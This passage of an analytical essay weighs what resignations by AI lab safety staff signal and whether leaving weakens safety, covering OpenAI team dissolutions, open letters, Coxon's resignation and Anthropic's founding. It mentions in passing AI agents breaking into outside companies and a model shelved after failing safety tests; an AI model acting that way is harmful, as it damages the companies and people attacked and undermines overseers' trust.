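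The commentary argues that these people had all lost trust in the companies and their leaders, since most had known about the risks when they joined. This is the best answer to the argument from mixed motives. Sharma and Hitzig objected to different things, but both also described commercial or organisational pressure on principles. Together, such accounts give some support to the claim that competition strains these companies, but not to the more specific claim that a particular lab skipped its safety tests.

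### Why counting departures misleads

The magazine interviewed only people who had left, and most news coverage has the same limitation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, though he acknowledged that he had mostly met colleagues who cared about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and he stayed. If some people with similar fears stay and others leave, fear alone does not explain a resignation.

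Ordinary turnover also produces clusters. Suppose that a lab has 100 safety staff and that 15 leave each year for reasons unconnected with safety, an average of 1.25 a month. If they leave independently, the chance that exactly k people leave in a given month is

e^(−1.25) × 1.25^k / k!

This gives about a 4% chance that four or more leave in any given month. Over a year, the lab has a 37% chance of at least one such month, and the chance that at least one of three similar labs has one is about 75%. A journalist could therefore report a sudden exodus in most years even if nothing had changed at any of the labs.

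Departures can also cause one another. In the invented example above, one public resignation raised an observer's estimate that a lab neglects safety from 30% to 63%. A second raises it to 87% if the two are independent, meaning that the first makes the second no more likely once we know whether the lab is careless:

(0.30 × 0.20²) / (0.30 × 0.20² + 0.70 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.87

But if the second person leaves only because a friend has gone, and would have done the same at a careful lab, the estimate stays at 63%. Most real cases probably fall in between. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that the departures from OpenAI's safety work were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up". But people who don't coordinate can still influence each other, because they share managers, hear the same rumours and notice when a respected colleague leaves. The 13 signatures on the "Right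 to Warn" letter should not count as 13 separate warnings either.

The table shows how these assumptions affect the estimate. In the silenced cases, 80% of the people who would have resigned in public leave quietly instead.

| What the observer sees in a year | Assumption | Estimate that the lab neglects safety |
|---|---|---|
| Two public resignations | Independent | 87% |
| Two public resignations | The first makes a colleague follow in 50% of careless labs and 30% of careful ones | 74% |
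| Two public resignations | The first wholly causes the second | 63% |
| No public resignation | Nobody silenced | 27% |
| No public resignation | 80% silenced at every lab | 29% |
| No public resignation | 80% silenced at careless labs only | 30% |
| One public resignation | 80% silenced at careless labs only | 26% |

If every lab silences people, a quiet year provides almost no reassurance. The value of a single public resignation stays at 63%, because silencing reduces warnings from careless and careful labs in the same proportion. The last row is more troubling. If only careless labs silence people, public criticism becomes slightly more common at careful ones, and an observer who doesn't know about the silencing will draw the wrong conclusion.

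People often leave quietly even without a non-disparagement agreement. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who had resigned since 1900 and found that fewer than one in ten protested publicly. Those officials had no vested equity to lose, so abolishing non-disparagement agreements would probably not make most unhappy lab employees speak. The sceptic's opponents can reply that a public protest is informative because people in senior posts rarely make one. But nobody has measured how much more often careless AI labs provoke such protests than careful labs do.

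## Whether leaving weakens safety inside the company

A public resignation informs outsiders, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the lab's next bad decision. Hirschman feared that the people best able to object are often the first to leave. How much a lab loses depends on how much influence the departing employee had and on what their colleagues do afterwards.

### The case for staying

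Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the case for staying in January 2025. He imagined a careless company, racing to build powerful AI, in which only ten employees seriously worried that its systems might act against human interests. Managers occasionally mentioned the risk but did little about it. Shlegeris thought these ten could still make a disaster less likely. Staff at many young companies can start projects without asking permission, so the ten could get a good deal done if their work used few resources and did not get in anyone's way. They would have to be tactful, because the company would keep them only while tolerating them was easier than firing them. They could also gather evidence of danger that might later persuade people with more power.

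Shlegeris usually advises worried staff not to leave a company with very few safety employees, though he says it depends on their skills. He thought the argument for staying was much weaker at Anthropic, where many other people would try to implement reasonable precautions. If he is right, departures do the most damage at labs where the fewest people care about safety. He also said that most of the people he knew who had left over a lack of caution had not criticised their employer afterwards. They had left mainly because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Such departures remove an internal critic without warning the public.

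Critics replied that Shlegeris overrated what ten people could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful precaution affects other people's work, because any change to a large company's software might break something. The same critic thought ten very well-chosen people might achieve something, but ten typical safety researchers probably would not.

They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris suggested that ten people, 1% of a lab with 1,000 researchers, might get 3% of its computing power. The critic thought 0.3% more likely but accepted that they could do useful work even with that. Another critic pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team. OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If a lab's capacity tripled every year, 20% of its original capacity would be about 7%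 of the total after one year and 2% after two.

### The case for leaving

The online appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges lab employees to resign at once, mainly on the moral ground that nobody should help build something that may kill everyone. One reader, who put the chance of that outcome above 50%, still disagreed, expecting a replacement to be almost as good at making AI more capable and to care far less about the danger. The reader thought it better for worried staff to stay until many of them could demand a pause together. The appeal's author suggested that they strike now, since firing famous researchers would look terrible, but the reader thought the company would fire them anyway.

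The replacement argument is easier to judge with its parts separated. Let s be how much more a person reduces risk inside the lab than their replacement would, a how much more they speed up dangerous work than the replacement would, and o the good they could do outside, including by warning the public. Staying is better if

s > a + o

A safety researcher whom the lab would not replace may have a large s. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably had a small one, so the case for leaving was stronger for him. Labs pay enormous sums for the best researchers, which suggests they do not regard the next candidate as equally good. This is evidence against the assumption, in the reader's objection, that a is close to zero.

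The strongest argument for leaving is that employees who stay also lose influence when managers stop listening. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before he quit, and Robinson said that staff there rarely had time to consider big changes. Another former OpenAI employee said in 2025 that the company kept safety information so compartmentalised that they could never tell what it had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Staff who don't know about a promise can't object when the company breaks it. An ignored critic may even do harm by staying, as George Ball arguably did in Johnson's administration. But outsiders can rarely check whether someone's influence had really run out, and a person who wants to leave has a motive to believe it had.

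### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI gave the superalignment team four years to finish its work, but the team lasted ten months. When Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI moved its members into other research groups, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the company's alignment work. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Kokotajlo estimated that almost half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by then. OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team in October, when Miles Brundage left.

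This looks like the drain that Hirschman described, but the superalignment team had already lost influence before its leaders left. It was short of computing power while both were still there, and Leike gave the loss of influence as a reason for leaving. Their exit probably made things worse, since a company can more easily dissolve a team that has no leaders. Nobody can say how much worse, because the team might have declined anyway.

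OpenAI has also broken up teams whose leaders had not resigned. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company closed that team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team had promoted OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied the report. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, OpenAI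 had given the work to senior staff in existing teams, so the dispute is largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

Resignations do not explain this change well. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July, but Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness, stayed and moved to work on AI that improves itself. The Next Web made a reasonable argument for the change, that engineers may find it harder to ignore warnings from specialists who sit beside them than from a central team. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together.

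OpenAI could still hold back a model after these losses. In August it slowed work on one whose hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. These decisions are good evidence against the claim that two years of departures had left nobody able to stop a launch. They are weaker evidence that managers were listening to objections, because a failed test gives managers a reason to stop even if no employee dares to object. Testing rules can also stay in force after the people who wrote them leave. It is also unclear how much credit the remaining staff deserve, since Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face had made any further accident much more embarrassing.

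### Threats and open letters

OpenAI's employees have once forced the company to reverse a major decision. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

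The threat met both conditions for successful voice in the game described earlier. Microsoft's offer gave employees a good alternative, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. But they used this power to reinstate a chief executive whom the directors were supposed to restrain. Many also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Six months later, employees did not revolt on a similar scale when Leike complained about safety. The episode shows that a lab's staff can be very powerful when almost all of them want the same thing, but they have not yet united like this over safety.

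In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control. Many more lab employees were willing to give their names than in 2024, when all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous. Resignations had not removed everyone who worried about safety. Leike signed the 2026 statement as an Anthropic employee.

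But signing carried much less risk than signing the earlier letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, and they asked nothing of their employers. Employees who signed were also agreeing with their bosses, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too. Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, writing that he would like labs to start designing slowdown mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company or country was willing to stop alone. If most staff agree with Gao, they may see little point in pressing their own managers to slow down.

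### How Coxon's colleagues and chief executive responded

Coxon's resignation that September led people who had stayed to speak more openly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to", according to The Next Web. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the company, recommended Coxon's posts and wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and that he stayed because he hoped his work would make extinction less likely.

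Hubinger and Marks were replying directly to Coxon, so his departure prompted what they wrote. But their concern predated it, since Marks had already signed the July statement. The exchange resembles Hirschman's account of East Germany more than his account of the Nigerian railway, because one person's exit gave others an occasion to object.

Their support also made the warning harder to dismiss. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had endorsed it. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's 169 million views with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and attributed the difference to the insiders who confirmed what Coxon said. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of their support is hard to separate from other causes. Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic's stock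 market listing and soon after AI agents had broken into outside companies. The Wall Street Journal also published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post.

Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but he and Coxon disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", whereas Amodei had argued in an essay the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement required nothing of him and changed nothing. That may be too harsh, because Anthropic's managers would find it hard to punish an employee for a fear that their chief executive has endorsed on television, although a leader can also weaken critics' opposition by agreeing with them.

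Amodei had signed the July statement too, so his view did not come from Coxon's resignation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that several AI chief executives called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post, adding to the surge of public attention. Coxon's resignation may well have affected when they spoke, but their stated concerns predated it.

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The announcement came the day after Coxon's post, but the foundation had almost certainly chosen Christiano before then. His appointment shows that people can still have influence after leaving. Christiano, who said publicly that he expected people to "permanently lose control"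 of superintelligence built without better alignment, now sits on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, though he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

### Refusing work instead of resigning

An election-defence campaigner has used research on democracies to argue that lab employees can achieve more by staying and refusing particular tasks than by resigning. The research, *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025), examined a random sample of periods in which elected governments were eroding democratic institutions. It recorded the actions of resistance campaigns and of people in four "pillars of support", the institutions whose cooperation a government relies on.

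When a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach to a pillar, the pillar moved towards defending democracy about 39% of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign. Among people inside the pillars, refusing to cooperate succeeded in 67% of cases and verbal protest in 33%. Protest of some kind still made up 57% of the 293 tactics in the data. On this evidence, Coxon's public statement was the less successful kind of tactic, and an engineer who stayed but refused to train a dangerous model would have a better chance of success.

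Most of the people who defected in these countries risked their careers and friendships, not prison, which makes their situation closer to that of lab employees than it first seems. But the comparison has serious weaknesses. A lab can give one engineer's task to a colleague, whereas a government may be unable to replace a civil service or an army that refuses an order. Defenders of democracy can also usually point to a constitution or an election result, while lab employees have no agreed rule about when a model is too dangerous to build.

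The figures come from a small number of cases and show only correlation. People are probably more willing to refuse an order when they already expect their side to win, which would make refusal look more effective than it is. The study is a good reason for worried staff to consider refusing work as a group, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023, but its percentages are weak evidence of what one person could achieve alone.

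### Leaving to found a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he gave distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving. He had argued for exit over voice in 2024, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that people should instead leave with colleagues they trust and pursue their own. He has also said that the two companies would find out "who wins in the market", according to Business Today (2026).

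On a favourable reading, Anthropic influences OpenAI by example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But outside researchers had helped to develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic may have made it easier for the others to agree to such policies, but they might have done so anyway.

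On the unfavourable reading, Anthropic's founders gave OpenAI another competitor. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI shortly before it hurried to release ChatGPT. If that account is right, people who left because they distrusted OpenAI helped to make it move faster. Anthropic can be responsible for only part of the competitive pressure on OpenAI, because Google and others would have competed anyway.

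Anthropic has also made it easier for worried staff to leave OpenAI. Leike was able to continue his research at Anthropic within weeks of resigning. A reporter who interviewed Coxon said in a PBS broadcast on TPT that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Each such move may strengthen safety work at Anthropic while leaving OpenAI with one fewer person to object. Safety work at OpenAI continued after Anthropic's founders left, and the company set up its superalignment team more than two years later.
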